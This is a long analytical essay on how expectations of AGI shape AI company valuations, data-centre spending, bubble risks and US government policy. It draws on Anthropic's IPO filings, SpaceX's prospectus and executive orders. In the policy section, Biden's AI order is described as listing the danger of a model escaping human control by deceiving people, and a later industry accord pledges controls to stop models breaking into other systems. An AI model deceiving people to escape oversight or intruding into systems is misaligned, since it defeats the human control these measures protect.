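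A company's accounts can't show how much of its investment depends on belief in AGI, because it can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a more powerful model the next. Anthropic earns its money from products that people already use. But according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the plan it has given investors is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI. He reports that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Shareholders who only wanted to invest in coding tools are therefore funding this plan too.

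A share price can also depend on AGI when most buyers doubt that AGI is coming. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company's ordinary business is worth $1 trillion and that buyers see a 5% chance of AGI arriving and adding $15 trillion. That chance is worth 5% of $15 trillion, or $750 billion, so a fair price for the company is $1.75 trillion, and AGI accounts for 43% of it. Critics who say that trillions depend on AGI could therefore be right even if few investors expect it to arrive.

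### What the companies spend and earn

Scherer put the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware later reported, citing a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans again. These totals cover all capital spending, including things like Amazon's warehouses as well as AI data centres.

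Anthropic has published the best figures on what AI earns, because US law requires a company to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It released its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and updated it in November.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Loss of $693 million |
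| July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | Adjusted profit of about 11% of revenue |

The 2025 figures come from The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relies on what Reuters saw of an earlier draft, and those for the first half of 2026 come from the same paper's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Zvi takes the 11% from Bloomberg. That figure is adjusted, which usually means a company has left out some costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the losses above it. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion in revenue for the nine months to the end of September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

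Some reports lead with a much more alarming number, a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge, not money Anthropic spent. The company had raised money with financial instruments that can turn into shares, and the amount it owed their holders rose with the company's value. Zvi calls Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the same six months. But a company can take in more cash than it spends while making an operating loss, for example if customers pay in advance, so it is safer to say that Anthropic was close to breaking even by the summer.

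Anthropic has grown faster than it planned. In November 2025 it was planning for $15.2 billion of revenue in 2026 and as much as $70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It passed the 2026 figure within six months. If it kept selling at its July to September rate for a year, it would take in about $68 billion, nearly reaching the 2028 figure two years early.

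OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, so its numbers are less certain. The Decoder reported that it expected to reach $20 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2025 and hoped for $200 billion in 2030, when it would first break even. On 29 September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. In August the press had reported just over $40 billion. A jump that large in less than seven weeks suggests the two figures may measure different things.

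### What SpaceX told investors

Maréchal writes that a major part of SpaceX's pitch "hinges on the claim" that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence, and links to the prospectus the company prepared for European investors in June. Press accounts of its American filing support part of this. SpaceX estimates its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn if it won every possible customer, at as much as $28.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, or 93%, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), while space travel and satellite internet add about $2 trillion.

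AI is central to the pitch, but most of the $26.5 trillion comes from enterprise applications (software for businesses), which are very different from the sentient, all-powerful beings in Maréchal's essay. Her claim that the pitch relies on AGI arriving soon is still unconfirmed and is best read as her interpretation of the document.

The size of the number gives her interpretation some support. A market of $26.5 trillion is not far below the yearly output of the US economy, and many times what businesses now spend on software. AI could earn that much only by doing a large share of the work people do today, and a system that could do that would come close to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. However, a total addressable market is an upper limit on revenue, not a forecast. Companies about to sell shares like to make it as high as they can, and SpaceX did not promise to earn even 1% of it.

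SpaceX's lawyers were more cautious, and the company warned investors that its plans for AI data centres in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make money, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires such warnings, so they don't show that Musk has doubts.

PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* interprets the prospectus to mean that the winners in AI will be the companies that own the energy, chips, networks and orbits, rather than those that write the best software. If so, a bet on SpaceX would depend less on AGI, because a power supply or a satellite network has other uses. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and buildings, about three-quarters of its capital spending, and its AI business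 lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

In Programmable Mutter's *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, Farrell suspects that this is the first major share prospectus to need a glossary entry for "Kardashev II Civilization", a society that uses all the energy of its star. Drawing on a book about Musk by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, he calls this kind of mythology about the future "a promissory note" that Musk can exchange for money and political influence now.

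### How expectations raise money

In Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, the process behind that exchange gets a name. Ordinary hype follows a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague later time, so that nobody can check the promise now and the excitement can last for decades. Put in order, his account runs roughly like this:

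1. Somebody names a goal without defining it. Because "general" intelligence could mean almost anything, a drug company, an army and a bank can each imagine what they would do with it. A company that promises one narrow product finds it harder to recover when that product fails.
2. Founders and investors make the goal vivid with essays, interviews, scenarios and technical papers. He calls these "sociotechnical fictions", because they describe things that don't exist but borrow the authority of science.
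3. A real success makes the larger promise more believable. His example is ChatGPT, which seemed to confirm an OpenAI paper of 2020 saying that bigger models work better.
4. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, put money in. They expect most of their investments to fail and a few to repay everything, so a small chance of an enormous return attracts them, and they encourage founders to overpromise.
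5. The money pays for data centres and better models, which attract more attention and more money. Since the date of AGI remains uncertain, no single disappointment ends the process.

He cites Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company. He says the second was explicitly meant to fund AGI research.

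This is a plausible description of how a start-up with no profits can raise billions, but the evidence for it is limited. Belsunces Gonçalves works from public statements by industry leaders and did not ask investors why they invested. Microsoft might have paid $10 billion for a good chatbot without expecting AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which many of the investors would dispute.

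He counts warnings of extinction as part of the same hype, because they make AGI look powerful and close. That may be true of a founder who warns about AI while raising money to build it. But someone who warns of the risks and wants companies to stop is asking investors to put in less, so it would be odd to hold that person responsible for spending on data centres. The theory applies best to boosters, who promise investors large returns from AGI.

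Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote in 2025 that AGI had no clear path to profit. It still has none, but AI companies now earn a great deal from the products they build while pursuing it. That revenue can end the kind of hype he describes, because investors can now judge Anthropic by its sales, without any theory about AGI. But strong sales can also prolong the hype by making the promise of AGI easier to believe, as ChatGPT did.

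### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested earlier in the month. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion counting all the shares that staff and others are due to receive, or $1.27 trillion without them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately. The public sale beat the record SpaceX set in June, when its initial sale raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

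Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026). Investors had spent weeks asking whether the heavy spending on AI would pay off, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had just lost its chief executive. This suggests that investors were distinguishing between AI companies rather than buying anything connected with AI. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager whom Moran quotes, thinks the market is moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" to asking what that computing power produces.

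At the closing price, investors were paying about 26 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its summer rate. That is very expensive, but it doesn't prove that they expect AGI. Suppose that investors one day value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, and that it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. To be worth $1.75 trillion, it would then need a profit of $70 billion on revenue of $233 billion, or 3.4 times its summer rate. Anthropic's sales grew about thirteenfold in a year, so someone could pay $97 a share expecting only a few more good years of selling to businesses. To earn a high return at that price, they would need much more than that.

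Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of their order, so real demand was probably lower. PitchBook valued the shares at $79 and expects 2027 to be their weakest year, because staff and early investors will then be free to sell.

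The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, which gives about 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to describing the business. In the same document, Anthropic claimed that AI will change the world economy far more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". If the fears are justified, nobody will be alive to regret the purchase, and if they are overblown, the investors get rich.

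Given this argument, a warning of extinction needn't lower a share price much, but investors could still lose in ways it doesn't cover. Anyone who expected extinction within a few years would do better to spend the money now than invest it. If AGI arrives and kills nobody, competition could still push prices down until most of the benefit went to customers, or governments could tax the gains heavily. Shareholders therefore need AGI to arrive, to be safe, and to be profitable for their own company.

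On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release new models and not to bend to "either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic had told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. So even the ordinary part of its business depends on AI continuing to improve.

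### An illustrative break-even

If the four big technology companies spend $725 billion in 2026 and the equipment is worthless after five years, AI must earn roughly $145 billion a year to cover the cost, before electricity and staff. Anthropic's summer revenue rate of $68 billion a year and OpenAI's unconfirmed $70 billion add up to $138 billion, which looks very close to break-even.

It isn't, because most of that revenue never reaches the companies that own the data centres. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If every AI company passed on the same share, and the owners had no other income from AI, customers would have to spend $145 billion divided by 0.55, or $264 billion a year. That is 1.9 times the $138 billion. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

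| Assumption | Cost per year | AI revenue needed at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending, written off over five years | $145 billion | $264 billion |
| The same, with a 10% yearly return for investors | $191 billion | $348 billion |
| 2026 spending, written off over three years | $242 billion | $439 billion |
| 2025 and 2026 spending together, over five years | $227 billion | $413 billion |
| Spending $725 billion every year, once five years have built up | $725 billion | $1,318 billion |

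This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI, Meta uses it to place advertisements, and all of them rent computers to customers who have nothing to do with AI. Part of the $725 billion isn't for AI, and buildings last much longer than five years. The calculation is too optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out power, staff, and spending by SpaceX and every other company that builds data centres, and it assumes that sales continue at their best recent rate. The OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources.

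Even so, the calculation helps show which spending depends on AGI. Customers could cover most of the one-year figures in the table without AGI if sales doubled or tripled, and Anthropic's sales have lately grown much faster than that. The last row shows that if companies keep spending at this level, AI must bring in about $1.3 trillion a year by the early 2030s, nearly ten times what the two leading developers earn now. Ordinary software might earn that much, but anyone who expects it to do so that quickly already believes something quite close to the boosters' forecast.

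Anthropic has also made agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times count reported by The Indian Express. Some depend on conditions, and the final bill may be lower. The full amount averages $81 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue. To cover that while computing continued to take 55% of its revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $147 billion a year, roughly double its summer rate.

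### Who loses if the expectations fail

Shareholders would lose first, and many of them didn't choose to invest in AI. The eight most valuable US companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, and Scherer says all eight are deeply invested in AI. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index has almost $40,000 in those companies. If the eight companies lost half their value and nothing else changed, that person would lose nearly $20,000.

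Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). About 956 million of the 980 million shares were new, so most of the money went to the company, although critics sometimes describe such sales as a way for insiders to unload shares on the public. The restrictions on insiders' selling end in stages in 2027, and investors who bought in November will then see whether staff choose to keep their shares.

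Pension savers are exposed through the same index funds, which have to buy whatever joins the index. SpaceX and Anthropic were not yet in the S&P 500 when Anthropic listed. The newsletter writer zeithistoriker claims in *SpaceX cometh (bundled with World Baby and Sanctions)* that Nasdaq changed its rules to get SpaceX shares into people's pension funds faster. This is only one commentator's account of Nasdaq's motives, but a faster route into an index means that savers buy sooner, whatever the price. Scherer adds that the Trump administration has removed rules that kept private fund managers away from workers' retirement accounts.

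Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but they increasingly borrow. SpaceX alone owed $29.1 billion at the end of March. Scherer says much of the borrowed money comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system with little regulation. He points out that many of the loans fall due within a few years. A borrower who expects AI to become profitable in 2032 may have to repay in 2029, and could go bankrupt even if the forecast is right. Companies that build data centres for Anthropic and OpenAI face a similar danger, because they borrow against payments their customers have promised to make later.

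Electricity customers can lose money even if they have invested nothing. A data centre may need as much power as a city, so the local utility builds power stations and lines for it. Regulators usually let the utility recover the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data centre closes after six years or never opens, households and other businesses have to pay for the equipment built to supply it. Regulators can prevent much of this. In 2025, Ohio's regulators required large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Where there are no such terms, other customers bear the risk that a data centre will use less power than forecast.

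Many US states already subsidise data centres by charging no sales tax on their equipment. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of its exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state won't get that money back even if AGI arrives, and if it doesn't, the state could also lose the jobs and property tax it hoped for in return. Local governments that rely on tax from data centres would then have to cut services or raise other taxes.

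Most of the money at stake is private. Technology companies back even Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed. The public's larger exposure would come after a crash, when tax receipts fall and governments decide whether to rescue lenders. The public's losses would then be much the same whether investors had believed in AGI or had merely hoped to sell in time.

### Scherer's bubble and the reply from revenue

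Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, thinks the real threat from AI is this crash, which he expects to put Americans out of work, rather than machines taking over. He argues that language models only predict what text a user expects, without understanding anything, so they will always make errors and can't replace many workers. He says AI has produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy and that the vast majority of companies see no return on it. He also says many employers who claim to be replacing staff with AI are using it as an excuse for layoffs they had already planned.

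The most useful part of his argument, which doesn't depend on any of that, is his claim that a crash is likely even if AI transforms the economy, so long as it does so more slowly than the markets expect. Something similar happened with the internet. People who said in 1999 that it would change everything were right, but many investors in the companies that laid its cables lost nearly all their money. AGI sceptics and people who expect AGI in fifteen years should therefore both worry about these loans.

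The podcaster Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic's prospectus has refuted the idea of a bubble. He calls it "the final nail in the coffin" for people who agree with Ed Zitron, the technology writer from whom Scherer takes the phrase "cash incinerator". He says running the models for customers "is printing money". Shapira has followed Yudkowsky since 2007 and hosts a show called Doom Debates, and he believes AI may destroy us partly because he thinks it works so well.

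The figures refute some of what Scherer wrote. He said that all the leading developers were losing billions a year, which was true of Anthropic in 2025 but not in the first half of 2026. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. For every $100 that a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900, even after accounting for those who left. Few businesses would increase their spending ninefold on something they had tried for a year and found useless.

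His best-known evidence is also dated. He cites a study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, though they thought it had made them faster by about as much. METR ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well. The study is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity, but it is weak evidence about the tools on sale now. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for programming.

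But revenue doesn't settle the matter in Shapira's favour either, because it measures what customers pay, while Scherer's point about productivity concerns whether they earn more as a result. Some customers are probably start-ups that pay with their own investors' money and would stop if the funding did. Nvidia also invests in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies that need chips, so some of the industry's money circulates among the same companies. Growth also slowed over the summer. Zvi calls a 45% rise in three months "not good growth", which makes sense given how much future growth Anthropic has already committed to pay for. Shapira has shown that demand is real, but Scherer can answer that it was also real in 1999, during the dot-com bubble.

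Scherer also wants policymakers to reject the claim that AI is about to transform everything, because accepting it lets the industry set the terms of the debate, whereas a risk advocate wants them to take the claim seriously enough to slow the companies down. Investors who lent money on the assumption of rapid progress stand to lose if the boosters are wrong about the technology, but also if governments slow the companies down. If governments imposed a two-year pause on more powerful models, the chips would keep losing value and the loans would still fall due.

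### What an unfulfilled promise leaves behind

Cole Donovan, who worked on science policy in the White House, is less concerned with investors than with what hype does to a research field. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025), he draws on his experience as a longtime supporter of fusion energy. Promoters say that the hardest problems needn't be solved before the next stage, and money goes to quick wins, leaving too little for the real engineering. Fusion researchers at least know what they are aiming for, he says, whereas nobody has agreed how to measure a superintelligence or shown that today's chips and models are the right way to build one.

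Donovan thinks a failed prediction of imminent superintelligence would do more than embarrass the people who made it, because its supporters use it as a reason to neglect other problems. If a superintelligence will soon solve climate change, there seems little point in spending money on it now. He says that by the time the promise fails, society will have put its resources into a dirty electricity grid instead of clean energy, moved money from teaching to chatbots, dismantled climate monitoring, weakened social safety nets and made the rich richer. A real superintelligence would still need observations of the world, so cutting the instruments that collect them would be foolish even if the believers are right.

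In December 2025, Donovan described the models as "bad at math". That is no longer true, but his argument about neglected problems doesn't depend on it. High revenue doesn't refute his argument either, because an industry can make money for its owners while the public is left with a grid, a school system or a research programme that has declined from neglect.

Donovan's argument is weakest on causation. A government might cut climate monitoring because officials expect AI to make it unnecessary, or because they dislike what the monitoring finds. Donovan partly concedes this when he calls the whole thing "a very different political project", whose supporters may see the damage as a benefit. If so, they would have wanted the same cuts even if they didn't believe in superintelligence, and proving that AGI is far away would not stop them. His argument is more convincing about electricity. Companies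 are building data centres because they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and where a utility keeps an old coal plant open to supply them, the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air even if demand doesn't grow as expected.

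## How claims about imminent AGI have shaped government policy

Officials may have wanted the climate monitoring cuts that Donovan discusses anyway, and the same difficulty arises with nearly every policy that critics trace to belief in AGI. Politicians' frequent talk of superintelligence is weak evidence that they act on it. They may have picked up the word from a lobbyist, or put it at the top of a plan that their staff wrote for other reasons. A decision they would not have made if they had expected AI to stay roughly as capable as it is would be much stronger evidence. Nobody can test directly what officials would have done in 2025 with different beliefs, but one can check whether the same people wanted the same thing before they had heard of AGI, and whether the details of a policy make sense without that expectation.

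### Staff, testimony and campaign money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, chose and placed these fellows. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from harms such as biased software. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and doesn't tell its fellows what to advise. Other organisations also pay for experts to work in Congress, which has few of its own, and senators of any opinion can use someone who understands language models. The fellowships show that risk advocates had access, but they don't show that it changed any votes.

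Staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, a RAND spokesman confirmed. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The order required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than anyone was known to have used. The dangers it listed included a model escaping human control by deceiving people. The threshold suggests that officials expected larger models that might be dangerous, but not necessarily AGI within a few years.

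Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Risk advocates then had more success in the states. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and New York followed with a similar one. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with national policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The stated reason was that fifty sets of rules would be costly and hold back innovation. American businesses make this argument about many subjects, and it does not depend on whether AGI arrives.

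Testimony has also influenced Congress, but the same witness can use the same forecast to support different policies. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong, and he suggested an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He had not become less certain about AGI, and a month after the second hearing he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In his case, at least, the forecast can't explain why he asked for something different. Between the two hearings, OpenAI had become much larger and the party in power had changed.

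Both camps also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee (a group that raises money to influence elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It wants light national rules and no state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI law and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI. Legislators who see this learn that writing AI rules can draw well-funded attacks, whatever they or voters think about superintelligence.

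### The race with China

American officials usually defend fast AI development by pointing to China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, in The News International, interprets this to mean that speed is a safeguard, because a country that falls behind faces greater risk from its adversaries.

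The argument that a country should lead in AI has two versions. The modest version is that AI is useful to armies and businesses, so it's better to be ahead, as it was with jet engines. This requires no belief in AGI. The stronger version is that the first country to build AGI gains an advantage that no other can ever reverse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in a widely read 2024 essay, writing that AGI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. The stronger version can justify almost any expense or risk, because coming second would be permanent.

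*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, attacks the stronger version. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, calls it eschatology, the branch of theology about the end of the world. He says people can use it to justify anything because it contradicts itself, just as a contradiction in logic lets you prove any statement. His main example is Henry Kissinger's posthumous book with former Google head Eric Schmidt and others. The book predicts that AI will leave leaders unable to trust even their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill people with great precision and little uncertainty.

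The contradiction is less serious than Lindsay makes it sound. A drone can hit exactly the man it was aimed at even if the general doesn't know whether to believe the report that identified him as a target. Lindsay is more convincing about war itself. Sensors and automatic weapons can observe and act, and AI can fill in missing data, but somebody still has to decide what a war is for and what it's worth. He thinks these decisions are as much a human job as they were in the Bronze Age. He therefore worries about more ordinary failures, such as officers trusting a system too much, or a government starting a war because it expects AI to win it quickly. He also points out that arms companies gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory in the race.

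Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, but he defines AGI as a single system better than people at everything, which is a stricter definition than many forecasters use. He also doesn't name a decision that the AGI story changed. The evidence from the obvious candidates is mixed. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which clearly reflects the belief, but Congress has not created one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the project nearest to such a programme, an Energy Department effort to connect national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data. It is meant to speed up research with AI, which a government could want even if it expected no AGI.

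Claims about imminent AGI may also have shaped US limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Biden administration introduced the limits in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out, and justified them by citing Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance. Farrell thinks a bet on AGI was behind them. He has some support from Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, who said in 2025 that extremely capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. But concern about Chinese weapons programmes would be enough to explain the limits, so belief in AGI may have affected only how strict they were.

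Trump's own chip policy is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the argument, that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world for ever. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. Someone who believed the stronger version would not help the closest rival catch up in return for a share of the revenue. Yet Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", had used that version to reject a pause in AI development. He worried that China wouldn't join in and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

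If AGI would be as powerful as its believers claim, racing to build it is also more dangerous, which supporters of the race mention less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing raises America's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and the chance of an accident that kills everyone from 4% to 10%. Because racing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning and 6 to the chance of the accident, it is worth it only if the accident would be less than five times as bad as coming second, and the accident would kill the winners too. Sceptics of AGI can set both risks close to zero. But anyone who argues that AGI would make a Chinese victory unbearable also has to count what AGI might do in American hands.

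People who warn about AI risk reply that the race may not be necessary. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about extinction and that giving up on an agreement too soon is "a loser attitude". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates with China. If China refused, the United States would have lost some of its lead. Nobody knows what China would agree to, and the United States is unlikely to find out if its government has already decided it must win the race.

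### AI and the civil service cuts of 2025

In January 2025 Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a team led at first by Musk that cut federal staff and spending. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls telling someone close to the project, though not formally part of it, that removing the government's ability to make decisions would be bad for America. This was before DOGE was fully under way. The person replied, in Farrell's slight paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

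Choosing which scientists to fund takes the National Science Foundation a lot of money and paperwork. If a data centre will soon hold a "country of geniuses", as Amodei expects, there is little reason to keep that process going for another thirty years. Farrell says most human institutions then look like ageing assets that somebody should rip out. Amodei himself has not drawn this conclusion, and risk advocates had reasons to dislike the cuts, since the inspections and licences they want need civil servants.

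The conversation is close to the strong kind of evidence, because the person gave AGI as the reason losing competent officials didn't matter. But Farrell is quoting one unnamed person from memory, and that person was not making the decisions. It is now late 2026, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many short research tasks and cannot yet do the job of a research manager dismissed in 2025.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) adds a second link between AI and the cuts. AGI enthusiasts tend to see a bureaucracy as a way of passing orders down from the top, and they think its main fault is that people lower down fail to carry them out. An AI agent that does what it is told would, they think, fix that. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell contrasts this view with that of reformers who want to give officials more freedom to fix the problems they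 see. People confuse the two groups because both complain about slow government and like new software.

The wish to cut the federal workforce was much older than the forecast of imminent AGI. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Trump signed an order that would have made it easier to dismiss many civil servants. Farrell now says that AGI speculation "helped inspire" DOGE but that the cuts had "many overlapping causes". He would be surprised if Russell Vought, Trump's budget director and one of the main people behind the cuts, had been reading manifestos about machine government. The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* reports a different interpretation from the Harvard political theorist Danielle Allen, who thinks DOGE was putting into practice an extreme vision of the role that technology and a few of its richest leaders should have in the world. That vision is about who should rule,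 so people can hold it without expecting AGI by any particular date.

DOGE also used existing AI, sometimes very badly. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to label Department of Veterans Affairs contracts "munchable", meaning they could be cancelled, and that the model got the value of some of them wildly wrong. He could make this mistake by trusting a chatbot too much, without believing in superintelligence. Belief in AGI probably made a few people around DOGE more careless about what they destroyed, but it's unlikely to have decided whether the cuts would happen.

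### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that America should stop saying "artificial intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He then signed an executive order to replace the term, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September, according to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

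Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. The order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Its first section claims that today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But its third section defines the new term as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including software that recommends films.

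Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted before the order came out that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. That same week, the White House used the new name for America.gov, which is not the kind of system that people who fear or hope for superintelligence mean by the term. On the website, people can ask about government services and will later be able to renew a passport.

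The order thus deals almost entirely with terminology. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, it changes no statute, puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties. The exception may be a clause that gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one, and it is unclear from the order whether the proposal will be public. If Congress changed the definition, that could change which products fall under every law that now uses the term "artificial intelligence".

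Trump has gone further in his posts than in his order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. The rule would also make share filings harder to understand, because investors could not tell whether a company that "develops super intelligence" sells ordinary software, such as a scheduling app, or is trying to build a system more intelligent than all of humanity.

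AI's unpopularity best explains the new name, since a government that really thought superintelligence had arrived would presumably have done more than change a name. A Quinnipiac poll found that 71% of Americans wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Press reports describe the order as an attempt to repair AI's image.

Trump also signed a one-page accord that day with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The executives of Microsoft, Palantir and AMD came to the White House too but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised four layers of checks:

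- internal controls that monitor what their models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump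 and Industry Leaders*.

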